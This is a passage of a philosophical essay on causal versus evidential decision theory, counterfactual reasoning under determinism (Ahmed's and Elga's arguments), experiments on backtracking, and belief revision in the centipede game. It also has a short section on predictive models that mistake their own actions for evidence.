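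Defenders of the evidential theory, notably Ellery Eells in the 1980s, reply that she has more evidence than the table includes. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and she can tell whether she wants to. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke have the lesion no more often than those who resist. Once she takes her craving into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so it is also the right choice under the evidential theory. This reply, known as the tickle defence, works if the lesion acts only through something she can notice. If it also weakens people's resolve at the last moment, giving in is still evidence that she has it.

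The evidential theory looks stronger in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. An evidential theorist takes only the closed box and argues that people who do so end up richer. A causal theorist takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds a thousand dollars either way. She replies that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including Stalnaker,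 took the problem to show that rational choice requires causal or counterfactual reasoning. Others drew the opposite conclusion, and the dispute is still open.

The causal theory has a clear technical advantage for someone who is already certain what she will do. If she is sure she won't smoke, P(cancer | smoke) is undefined, but P(cancer | do(smoke)) is still 25 per cent. She gets this number by supposing that the lesion has no influence on her choice, though she believes it does.

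### Models that treat their own outputs as evidence

A program can treat its own actions as observations even if nobody intended it to. Pedro Ortega and colleagues showed in 2021 how this happens in sequence models, such as today's language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, so she always makes a profit. A model trained on records of her trades and profits, but not on the information she relied on, correctly learns that she profits whether she buys or sells.

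Then the model trades in her place. It buys or sells at random and profits only half the time, but it predicts a profit after every trade. When the trader bought, her buying was evidence that the stock would rise. The model still treats a purchase as evidence of a rise when the purchase is its own. More records of the trader would not help, because the model's predictions about her are already right. Similarly, a language model that guesses that Maxwell wrote a certain paper may treat the name in its own text as evidence and repeat the claim with more confidence.

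Douglas and colleagues describe a similar error about future actions. In a card game, a player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn gives an even chance of winning, and anything else loses. When people play at random, two-thirds of the winners start with a heart, because few of those who start with a diamond go on to play two more. A model trained to imitate these winners will usually start with a heart, though playing three diamonds would guarantee a win.

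Ortega and colleagues' remedy required an expert who could see the hidden information. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a model on its own actions also removes the first error and reduces the second. The training data would then include records of the model trader's own losses. Douglas and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this when they turn a language model into an assistant.

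### Do people reason this way?

Sloman and Lagnado tested Pearl's account on people in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (2002), and published the experiments more fully in 2005. They told some of their 238 students that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D definitely occurred. This is the firing squad example without the court. If people delete B's equation when they suppose that B did not occur, they should say that A would still have occurred, and that D would have too, because of C.

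About 80 per cent said that D would still have occurred, and 79 per cent said that A would have. Other students read "if A then B" instead of "A causes B", with the other links reworded in the same way. Only 57 per cent of them thought that D would still be true, and 36 per cent thought that A would be. People seem to cut B off from its cause only when they think of the connection as causal.

People's answers also depend on why the effect is absent. In another experiment, 78 students read that in every rocketship component A causes component B to operate. When Sloman and Lagnado asked, "Suppose component B were not operating, would component A still operate?", 68 per cent said yes. When the question was about B being prevented from operating, 89 per cent said yes. With the vaguer wording, some students may have assumed that B was off because A was off. An agent considering her own action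 faces something closer to the second question, because she supposes that she brings the action about.

Lance Rips found much more backtracking in 2010. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) reports that people's answers in such studies depended on how common the causes were, whether they worked reliably, and whether the effect needed one of them or both. Later, Rips and Brian Edwards used devices with the same structure as the firing squad, and nearly everyone said that if B had not operated, A would not have operated either. They said this less often when asked about B having "failed", a wording that suggests a fault in B itself.

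Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated that study with 40 people and got similar answers. For a reliable device whose last component needed both B and C, 24 people backtracked and only 8 gave answers consistent with Pearl's method. The researchers noticed that Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the final effect first, while Rips and Edwards's participants had mostly started with the initial cause. So they gave 320 people, 40 in each of eight conditions, the same questions in one order or the other, and locked each answer before showing the next question. People who had to consider the cause first were more likely to backtrack than those who started with the effect, most of whom did not.

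Theories that assign a single correct answer to "what if B had not operated?" do not predict that the order of the questions matters. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people work out only the part of the hypothetical situation they are asked about. Le and Ganea likewise found that adults answer backtracking questions inconsistently.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the word "would". Cumming and Winans (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Abduction*, argue that "would" is ill-suited to inferences from an effect to its cause, and that "would have to" allows them. "If A had not fired, the captain would not have signalled" does sound worse than "if A had not fired, the captain would have to have kept still". But this can't be a strict rule for everyone, because most people in the repeated study chose "A would not have operated", with a plain "would".

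### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Other theorists have given formal accounts of backtracking. In 2005, Eric Hiddleston proposed keeping every causal law and looking for the possibilities that differ least from what happened. In the firing squad without nerves, only two possibilities obey all four equations: either every event happens or none does. So if A had not fired, none of the other events would have happened either, and the prisoner would have lived, which is the opposite of Pearl's answer.

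Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* generalises the idea. Its interventions change the background variables but not the equations. To test a conditional, we find every minimal set of background changes that makes the "if" part true, and accept the conditional if the "then" part holds after each of them. This method covers suppositions such as "if A or B had held his fire", which Pearl sets aside, and it keeps the rule that *b* follows from "if *a* then *b*" and *a*.

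The answers now depend on which background variables the modeller includes. Suppose we add a variable for whether A refuses to shoot, so that he fires if the captain signals and he does not refuse. After an execution, there are two smallest changes that would have stopped A from firing. Either the court gives no order and the prisoner lives, or A refuses and the prisoner dies. By Vandenburgh's rule, we can then accept neither "the prisoner would have lived" nor "the prisoner would have died" unless we say why A didn't fire.

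Lucas and Kemp extend Pearl's method. They distinguish between supposing that someone makes B fail and supposing that we find B not working. In the second case, they let earlier conditions differ from the actual ones. Their model fits both Sloman and Lagnado's results and Rips's. The first kind of supposition is normally the right one for choosing an action, and the second is useful to an investigator asking what must have gone differently.

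### What the method needs

Treating an action as an intervention gives the right answer only if the arrows in the model are right. In the smoking lesion example, we stipulated that smoking is harmless. A real smoker who relied on that model would misjudge her risk even if she calculated correctly, and she couldn't detect the error by checking her calculation. If she acts and the result contradicts the prediction, she faces Duhem's problem again, because the arrows are among the auxiliary assumptions that could be wrong.

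Working out what would have happened in a particular case takes more than arrows and probabilities. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. If the drug does nothing, a patient who took it and stayed ill would have stayed ill without it too, but if it cures some and harms others, she would have recovered without it. Nobody can tell from the trial which explanation is true, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

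Some questions about groups are easier to answer. *Probabilistic Counterfactuals* shows how to combine trial results with records of patients who chose their own treatment. Suppose half of all patients choose the drug and 80 per cent of them recover, while the trial shows that 60 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone took it. Then 40 per cent of those who declined the drug would have recovered if they had taken it, because the average of 80 and 40 is 60.

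Finally, we must be able to separate the action from its causes without disturbing the rest of the model. Pearl can delete A = C and keep B = C because one rifleman's disobedience does not make the other disobey. Suppose instead that the riflemen had agreed the night before to obey or refuse together. If A then refuses because of the agreement, B refuses too and the prisoner lives. The original equations would give the wrong answer, so we would have to add the agreement to the model and intervene there. Newcomb's problem raises a similar difficulty, because whatever the predictor examined also produces the choice. And if the laws of nature and the distant past already fix what an agent does, she cannot suppose that she acts otherwise without also supposing that one of them was different.

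## A bet on the laws of nature: choosing when the act is already determined

In the firing squad example, Pearl could suppose that rifleman A did not fire by deleting the equation that made him obey. This is harder if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and a complete description of the world at one time entail everything that happens at every other time. A's shot then follows from the laws and the distant past, and there is no separate equation to delete.

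Suppose Suzie is about to lower her hand. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then the laws and the state of the world on a given day in 10 million BC together entail that she lowers it. If she supposes that she raises it instead, her supposition contradicts the combination of the laws and that past state. An agent that knows its own program can run into a similar contradiction, where the program takes the place of the laws.

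The contradiction is awkward for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act while holding fixed whatever the agent can't influence. Suzie can influence neither the distant past nor the laws, but as Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, she cannot hold both fixed and still vary her choice. She seems to have three options:

- She can keep the laws and suppose that the past was different.
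- She can keep the past and suppose that something broke the laws.
- She can refuse to consider what would happen if she raised her hand, on the grounds that she won't.

Refusing has worse consequences than it may seem to. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points out that if nothing would be different had an agent chosen differently, all her options are always equally good and no choice is ever irrational. Even someone who accepted this and said that deliberation is pointless in a deterministic world would still want to explain why things happen, and many good scientific explanations depend on what would have happened otherwise.

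### Small miracles or a different past

David Lewis held that if someone had acted differently, our laws of nature would have been briefly broken. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a preprint by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, explains Lewis's account with the example of Richard Nixon and a button on his washing machine. Nixon doesn't press it. To work out what would have happened if he had, we consider possible worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before the press. Then, in violation of our laws, a neuron fires that did not actually fire, and Nixon's finger moves. From then on everything obeys our laws, so his clothes are ready an hour later.

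Lewis called the neuron's firing a small miracle because it violates the laws of our world. It breaks no law of the imagined world, since Lewis took laws to be true regularities, and a regularity with an exception there is not a law there. Still, his account implies that if you had done anything differently today, one of our laws would have been false. Gallow remarks that, on this account, merely choosing not to read his paper would have had profound implications for fundamental physics.

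Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that when we imagine someone acting differently, we should keep the laws of nature the same and let the past differ. Suppose he did not blink a moment ago. On his view, if he had blinked, the world would have been very slightly different at a microscopic level, all the way back to the beginning of the universe. We can imagine such differences staying too small to notice until just before the blink. Other philosophers have supported similar views with statistical mechanics, which explains large-scale behaviour by the motions of many particles. The consequence is still strange, since nobody thinks blinking affects the early universe. Dorr can reply that the early universe would have been different, but the blink would not have caused the difference.

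For most decisions it doesn't matter who is right. If Suzie raises her hand at an auction, she buys the vase, whether a neuron misfired or some particles were in slightly different places long ago. The dispute matters only if she has a stake in the laws or the distant past, and Ahmed devised bets that give her one.

### Ahmed's bets

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, discusses a bet on the past and a bet on the laws. In the preprint's version of the bet on the past, Suzie must either raise or lower her hand, and she believes that the laws are deterministic. Let P be the claim that the state of the world on that Christmas Day, together with the actual laws, entails that she lowers it. Her payoffs are:

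| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | $1 | −$10 |

Whether P is true depends only on how things were in 10 million BC, so if we hold the past fixed, P has the same probability *p* whichever act we suppose. Raising is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and lowering is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Raising is $9 better for every value of *p*, so causal decision theory recommends it.

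But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses a dollar, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins a dollar. A bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time she followed the theory's advice. Holding the laws fixed and letting the past differ instead gives the better recommendation to lower her hand, since P would be true if she lowered it and false if she raised it.

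Gallow gives a simplified version of the bet on the laws. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever violates them. You can bet on the laws, which pays $10 if there is never a miracle and nothing if there is one. Or you can bet on a miracle, which pays $11 if there is one and $1 if there isn't.

Suppose we hold the past fixed, as Lewis does. If you are going to bet on the laws, you will get $10. If you had bet on a miracle instead, there would have been one and you would have got $11. If you are going to bet on a miracle, you will get $1. If you had bet on the laws instead, your bet would have required a miracle and you would have got nothing. In both cases the bet on a miracle looks $1 better, so the theory recommends it and you collect $1 instead of $10.

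Holding the laws fixed gives the right answer here too, but it gives the wrong answer for another bet that Gallow adds. You are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were *c*, and the payoffs are the same as before, except that "the initial conditions were *c*" replaces "there is no miracle". If the initial conditions would have been different had you chosen differently, the same reasoning implies that you should bet against *c*.

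| Bet | Advice if we hold the past fixed | Advice if we hold the laws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie's bet on the past | Raise, and lose $1 | Lower, and win $1 |
| The bet on the laws | Bet on a miracle, and win $1 | Bet on the laws, and win $10 |
| The bet on the initial conditions | Bet on *c*, and win $10 | Bet against *c*, and win $1 |

Ahmed thinks a causal decision theorist cannot defend either way of answering Suzie. His argument against holding the past fixed is that raising her hand is a bet that the laws of nature will fail. She can raise it while P is true only if something breaks the laws, so raising it pays $10 if they fail in the next few minutes and costs $1 if they hold. Lowering it pays $1 if they hold, as Suzie is certain they will, and costs $10 if they fail.

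Ahmed objects that a decision theory that lets the past vary would not be causal unless it said that everything we do influences the distant past. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* notes that a decision theory based on Dorr's view would give the recommendations Ahmed prefers. Someone who cares more about choosing well than about the name "causal" might therefore adopt it, though she would have to bet against the initial conditions in Gallow's example.

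Suzie's bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is never wrong, and many causal theorists already accept that people who take both boxes end up poorer. Ahmed has two replies. The first rests only on an informal poll in seminars and pubs, where everyone he asked preferred to lower their hand, including the causal theorists, who insisted that their theory must agree. The second, stronger reply is that Suzie only has to believe in determinism, as many sensible people do, and not in a supernatural predictor.

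### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no way of supposing an act can handle both kinds of bet, if supposing an act means replacing one's probabilities with new ones.

A physicist thinks that a particular deterministic theory, D, is more likely to be true than false. She must either raise her hand or keep it down. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises it. She might face either of two problems:

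- Betting on the laws: raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She wants only to be right.
- Newcomb on the past: she gets a large prize if H is true, and a small prize if she keeps her hand down.

Elga shows that the following three claims, each of them attractive to a causal decision theorist, are inconsistent:

- Bet: in the first problem, she should raise her hand.
- Two-box: in the second problem, she should keep it down. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, and whatever it was, keeping her hand down gets her the small prize as well.
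- Suppositional: the value of an act is its expected value according to the probabilities she gets by supposing that she does it. Evidential decision theory and the usual versions of causal decision theory all work this way, though they suppose differently.

The proof starts from the probabilities that result from supposing each act:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
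| Raise | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Keep down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are there because if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. In the first problem, raising her hand is right with probability *a*, and keeping it down is right with probability *d* + *f*. Bet therefore requires *a* > *d* + *f*, so *a* > *d*. In the second problem, the probability of the large prize is *a* + *b* if she raises her hand and *d* if she doesn't. If *a* + *b* were even slightly greater than *d*, a large enough prize would make raising better. Under Two-box, she should keep her hand down however large the prize is, so *a* + *b* is at most *d*, and therefore *a* cannot be greater than *d*.

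To keep H probable while supposing that her hand stays down, she has to suppose that D is probably false. But if D would probably be false, keeping her hand down looks like the way to win the bet on the laws.

Elga also gives a shorter proof that uses only one set of probabilities. Say the physicist is 60 per cent sure of D, and wants her confidence in D and in H to stay the same whichever act she supposes. If she supposes that she raises her hand, H is true whenever D is, so H is at least 60 per cent likely. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H is false whenever D is true, so H is at most 40 per cent likely, and her confidence in H has to change.

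A follower of Lewis has to reject Bet, while a follower of Dorr rejects Two-box, as evidential decision theorists do. Elga, a causal decision theorist, doesn't choose among the possible responses.

### Changing one's mind while deciding

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) rejects the proof's assumption that the physicist evaluates her acts with the same probabilities in both problems. The physicist may start with the same beliefs in both, but as she leans towards an act, she gets evidence about what the laws predict she will do.

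In Fusco's illustration, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and could take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. You start out 75 per cent confident that you will stay and that she has predicted this. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. You lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken, so you stay.

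Now suppose you face a Newcomb problem instead. Another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and you can collect an extra $5 by going to Secaucus. You should go whatever she predicted, and on the bus you become confident that she predicted you would go. You began both problems with the same beliefs, but you chose differently and ended with different beliefs. Fusco argues that the physicist can likewise raise her hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the past.

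If a single movement of her hand settles both bets, she can have only one set of final beliefs. But the payoffs then add up, and unless the small prize is worth more to her than being right about D, keeping her hand down is no longer better in every case. Causal decision theory is then not committed to either act. Fusco's own version also has a drawback, since it can allow more than one answer. In the simple New Jersey problem, it allows you either to stay or to ride to Secaucus, because by the time you arrive there you will be sure that $15 is waiting.

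Fusco's reply works against the argument from two problems, but it is hard to see how it answers Elga's shorter proof. Once the physicist has finished deliberating about either bet, she has one set of probabilities, and she is still more than 50 per cent sure of D. She therefore can't suppose the other act without changing her confidence in either D or H, even though she believes she influences neither. Fusco says her theory can recommend an act without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. But the physicist can't compare the act she has chosen with the alternative unless she has probabilities for D and H on the supposition that she takes the alternative.

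### Impossible worlds

Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard theory of counterfactuals, which implies that deterministic laws would be different if you acted differently. One of their remedies is to add impossible worlds. We can then suppose that Suzie raises her hand by considering a world where the past and the laws entail that she lowers it, nothing breaks the laws, and she raises it anyway. This lets us put positive numbers where Elga's table has zeros, so the physicist can keep her confidence in both D and H.

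Elga counts this as rejecting Suppositional, and warns that it gives up fairly fundamental assumptions. Ordinary probability theory assigns a contradictory scenario a probability of zero. We would also need rules for what happens in such a scenario, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement (explosion). Williamson and Sandgren's other remedy is to describe the bets with rigid designators, expressions such as "Benjamin Franklin" that refer to the same thing in every possible world. Elga thinks their use of rigid designators also needs new foundations.

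In another paper, Sandgren and Williamson exclude any combination of act and circumstances that the laws make impossible. For Suzie, that leaves only losing $1 by raising her hand and winning $1 by lowering it, so she should lower it. Elga classifies this as rejecting Two-box. Ahmed considers much the same move and objects that it abandons causal decision theory. Before Suzie knows what she will do, she thinks P may be true. If her act can't influence P, she must also allow that P might be true if she raised her hand.

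### Keeping the laws and the past in separate models

It might seem sensible to hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. Elga mentions this idea but does not see how to apply it to a bet that combines the two. Gallow's account explains why we may hold each of them fixed.

Gallow uses causal models like Pearl's. One model contains your choice and whether there is a miracle. Neither influences the other, so if you had chosen differently, there would still have been no miracle. A second model contains your choice and the initial conditions, and by the same reasoning, a different choice would have left the initial conditions unchanged. Gallow does not allow a single model with all three variables, because the variables in a model must be distinct. This requires at least that any combination of their values is possible, and no possible world has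 the same initial conditions, no miracle and a different choice.

Gallow therefore rejects a rule that most theories of counterfactuals accept. According to the rule, if B and C would each have been true, then whatever they together entail would also have been true. With it, "the initial conditions would have been the same" and "there would have been no miracle" would imply that you would have made the same choice after all.

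As a result, his theory has no answer for a bet on the combined claim that the initial conditions were *c* and there is no miracle. He thinks the right choice really is unclear, because you might control a combination without controlling either part. Suppose you have a coin that you never flip. You can't ensure that it lands heads, and you can't ensure that it lands tails. But you control whether it lands on neither, since you can flip it or leave it alone. This shows that such control is possible, but not that you have it over the combination of the laws and the initial conditions.

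Gallow's theory would not satisfy Ahmed either. It holds the past fixed in Suzie's bet, so it still recommends that she raise her hand, which loses her a dollar. Any theory that accepts Two-box because it holds the past fixed has the same result. Gallow and Fusco can defend causal decision theory against the charge that it bets against the laws, but they have to treat Suzie's loss as they treat the loss of the million dollars in Newcomb's problem.

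### Being unsure of the laws

Nobody is certain that a particular deterministic theory is true, but Elga's proofs do not require certainty. The physicist only has to think D more likely than not, so the problem need not be limited to imaginary agents. If she were only 30 per cent sure of D, there would be no conflict. Her confidence in H could be 50 per cent whichever act she supposed, because D would be false in many of the possibilities she considered and so would not determine her act.

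But the threshold is one half only because she has two options. Suppose she can hold up any number of fingers from one to ten, and wants her beliefs about D and about 1900 to stay the same whichever number she supposes she holds up. Then, for each number, her confidence that the state of the world in 1900 and D together entail that she holds up that number must be at least as high as her confidence in D. No state compatible with D can entail two different numbers, so the ten probabilities add up to at most 1. She therefore runs into a contradiction if she is more than 10 per cent sure of D.

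Fusco describes a different defence, by James Joyce. If D is true, one of the physicist's apparent options is impossible, though she doesn't know which, so she is not really facing a decision. She can therefore ignore the possibilities in which D is true. In the bet on the laws, this reasoning would lead her to deny D even if she were 99 per cent sure of it. Elga notes that Joyce's own view is more nuanced. Joyce mainly claims that cases like Newcomb on the past are not genuine Newcomb problems, so the argument for Two-box does not apply to them.

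Suzie's bet on the past doesn't depend on any particular theory. P refers to the actual laws, whatever they are, so she only has to believe that they are deterministic.

Ahmed argues that even chancy laws would not help. Suppose they imply that some ancient state of the world, Q, obtained in 20 per cent of cases where someone like Suzie raises her hand and in 80 per cent of cases where she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q obtained and costs $1 if it did not, while lowering pays $1 if Q obtained and costs $3 if it did not. Raising is $2 better either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. But people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, and people who lower them gain 20 cents. Suzie can suppose either act without contradicting the past or the laws, but she still faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time.

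## An unexpected move in the centipede game

Suzie could work out her winnings from her own act and the distant past. But when another person also has a choice to make, anyone testing a hypothetical action has to predict how that person will interpret it. Game theorists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly over the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981.

### Why Ann should stop at once

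Ann and Bob take turns, and each can either stop the game or let it continue. The payoffs, in dollars, come from one of the versions that Aumann (1998) analyses in *On the Centipede Game*:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann continues at move 3 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about their own money. Backward induction solves the game by starting at the end. At move 3, Ann would stop, because 4 is more than 3. Bob can predict this, so at move 2 he expects 3 if he continues and 4 if he stops, so he would stop. Ann can predict that too, so at move 1 she expects 1 if she continues and 2 if she stops. She should therefore stop at once, although both would have more money if they reached move 3.

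To justify stopping, Ann had to work out what Bob would do if she continued. But suppose the players have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Bob can then follow Ann's argument and conclude that she will stop at move 1. If she continues, she contradicts what he believed about her, and he has to give up at least one of his beliefs. Ann's argument assumed that he would still trust her to choose rationally at move 3.

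Treating her move as an intervention, as Pearl would, does not help Ann. She can set aside her own reasons for continuing, but Bob sees only that she continued, and he will ask why. Ann therefore has to predict Bob's backtracking even if she does none herself.

### What Bob might conclude

Let *q* be the probability, in Bob's opinion, that Ann would continue at move 3. If he stops, he gets 4. If he continues, he can expect 3(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 3 + 3*q*, so he should continue if *q* is more than one third. His estimate depends on how he explains her first move:

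| Bob's explanation | *q* | Value to Bob of continuing | Bob's best reply | What Ann ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She slipped. She meant to stop, and she makes such slips 1 time in 100. | 0.01 | 3.03 | stop | 1 |
| She is irrational and chooses at random. | 0.5 | 4.50 | continue | 4 |
| She has different payoffs. She is generous and wants the two of them to get as much as possible between them. | 1 | 6.00 | continue | 4 |
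| She has different beliefs. She expects him to continue, and will then stop. | 0 | 3.00 | stop | 1 |
| She is signalling. She wants him to think she is generous, and will then stop. | 0 | 3.00 | stop | 1 |

The last column assumes that Ann is actually selfish and would stop at move 3. Signalling generosity works only if Bob doesn't realise she is signalling.

Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Bob continuing at move 2. Continuing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to her, and stopping is worth 2, so she should continue if *p* is more than one third. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Bob will take her to be generous or erratic, continuing is worth $2.20. If she thinks the chance is 20 per cent, it is worth $1.60. The rules and payoffs are the same in both cases, so she also needs a belief about Bob to choose between continuing and stopping.

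### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann argued that common knowledge of rationality supplies what Ann needs. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that players who have it will reach the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The proof requires substantive rationality, meaning that each player would choose rationally at every one of their moves, including those they know they will never reach. Much of the criticism was about those unreached moves.

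In his 1998 paper, Aumann showed that the centipede game doesn't need this assumption. The players only need common knowledge that they will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach, which he calls material rationality. The proof is a reductio that starts from the latest move anyone reaches in any play of the game consistent with this common knowledge.

- Suppose it is move 3. Ann stops there, since she is rational. Bob knew at move 2 that she would, so he knew that he would get 3 by continuing and could have had 4. He therefore chose irrationally at a move he reached, which contradicts the assumption.
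- Suppose it is move 2. Then Ann knew at move 1 that Bob would stop, so she accepted 1 when she could have had 2. This is also a contradiction.

The latest move anyone reaches is therefore move 1, where Ann stops. Aumann points out that this proof doesn't rely on any claim about what the players would do at a move they don't reach.

The proof is sound, but I don't think it gives Ann a reason to stop. Its contradiction proves only that Ann does not continue, given the common knowledge, just as the traveller's contradiction proved only that she does not take the 8:15. Ann still has to know what Bob would do to see that she would lose by continuing. If she thought he was 40 per cent likely to continue, stopping would be irrational, so the theorem's assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply to her.

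### The critics

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987. He claims that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies once somebody had deviated from them, and he believes that this is now generally accepted. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote his description of an "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. Binmore thinks that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play. If Ann really does choose at random, Bob gives up 50 cents on average by following the theory and stopping at move 2.

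Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued in 1989 that players need not keep the beliefs they start with. Backward induction requires that Bob would still believe Ann is rational after she continued, but he might not, even if she is right that he believes it now.

Philip Reny pointed out that in many games, the players can't have common knowledge of rationality at every move, because some moves, such as move 2 here, are reached only if it fails. Ann can therefore destroy the common knowledge by continuing, and she might want to if she expects to do better against a puzzled Bob.

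In *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), Cristina Bicchieri addressed the problems and paradoxes that come from assuming common knowledge of rationality by assuming that the players know less. In the three-move game, backward induction works if Ann is rational, knows that Bob is rational, and knows that he trusts her to be rational at move 3. Bob does not have to know that she knows all this. If she surprises him by continuing, he can suppose that she had doubts about him, still trust her to choose rationally at move 3, and stop. But if he also knows that she had no such doubts, he cannot explain her move this way. The extra knowledge seemed to strengthen the argument, but it makes Ann's supposition contradictory.

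### Aumann and Stalnaker

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, the computer scientist Halpern recounts that at a 1998 conference Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution. Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher who developed the Ramsey test, then stated a theorem that it does not. Halpern showed that both theorems are correct, but they use different interpretations of "if the player were to reach this move".

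Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, explain the difference with another three-move game, in which Ann and Bob always get the same amount as each other:

| How the game ends | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 |
| Ann continues at move 3 | 3 |

By backward induction, both players should now continue every time, and they get 3 each. In Stalnaker's version, however, Ann may stop at once because she knows that Bob would stop at move 2. Bob knows that she will stop at once and that she would sensibly continue if they ever got to move 3. But if she surprised him by continuing at move 1, he would think that she might stop at move 3 after all and leave them both with nothing, so he would stop at move 2 and take the 1.

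Aumann counts this Bob as irrational because Bob knows at the start that Ann would continue at move 3, which makes planning to stop at move 2 a mistake. Stalnaker judges Bob's choice by what Bob would believe if the game reached move 2. By that standard both players are rational, and their rationality can be common knowledge even though they end up with 2 instead of 3.

The example is implausible as a prediction about real people. In the model, Bob's choice is rational as long as he doesn't know of a better one, so he only has to consider it possible that Ann would stop at move 3. To make the same choice while maximising his expected payoff, he would have to think it more than two-thirds likely that she would choose a payoff of 0 over 3. One odd move would rarely justify that belief. The example still shows that Aumann's conclusion needs an assumption about how people respond to surprises.

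Halpern identified an assumption under which common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, even if we judge rationality in Stalnaker's way. The assumption is that after a surprise, Bob still rules out any future behaviour of Ann's that he had ruled out before. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the players' beliefs about future moves stay fixed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* likewise traces the conflicting answers to different views about how players should change their beliefs after an unexpected move. AGM can't settle which view is right, because it permits any entrenchment order that respects logic. Binmore himself conceded in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if we suitably reinterpret "knowledge".

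Pacuit and Roy report that most specialists now favour a different condition, called strong belief in rationality. Each player keeps believing that the other is rational until the evidence makes this impossible. In the first game, Bob can still think that Ann is rational after she continues, if he supposes that she expected him to continue too. He then expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. Ann can foresee this, so she stops at move 1. Bob gives up his belief that Ann predicted him correctly rather than his belief that she is rational. That seems sensible if he knows she is an expert. With a stranger, I think generosity or confusion would be at least as likely as a wrong prediction.

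### Slips of the hand

In 1975 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating every surprise as a slip. He assumed that each time a player chooses, there is a small probability that their hand trembles and they make a move they did not intend, and that these slips are independent. Every move is then possible, so Bob can use ordinary conditional probability to work out what to believe after a surprise. Without slips, he would have to divide zero by zero. Selten then kept only the solutions that still hold as the probability of a slip shrinks towards zero.

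The backward induction prediction still holds in the first game. If slips happen 1 per cent of the time, Bob regards Ann's first move as an accident that she is unlikely to repeat, so he stops. Continuing is worth only about $1.03 to Ann, so she also stops unless she slips.

Whether Bob should attribute Ann's move to a slip depends on what else could explain it. Suppose that selfish players continue only by accident, 1 per cent of the time, and that 5 per cent of players are generous and always continue. After Ann continues, the probability that she is generous is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 84 per cent, so Bob should continue too. He should stop only if fewer than about 0.5 per cent of players are generous. In Dorling's calculation about the Moon, the division of blame also depended on how well the rival explanations accounted for the result.

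Slips are even harder to believe in when the game is longer. If Ann continues ten times in a row, Selten's account requires ten independent accidents, which have a combined probability of 1 in 10²⁰. Even if Bob initially thought that only one person in a million always continues, he should now be almost certain that Ann is such a person.

### What people do

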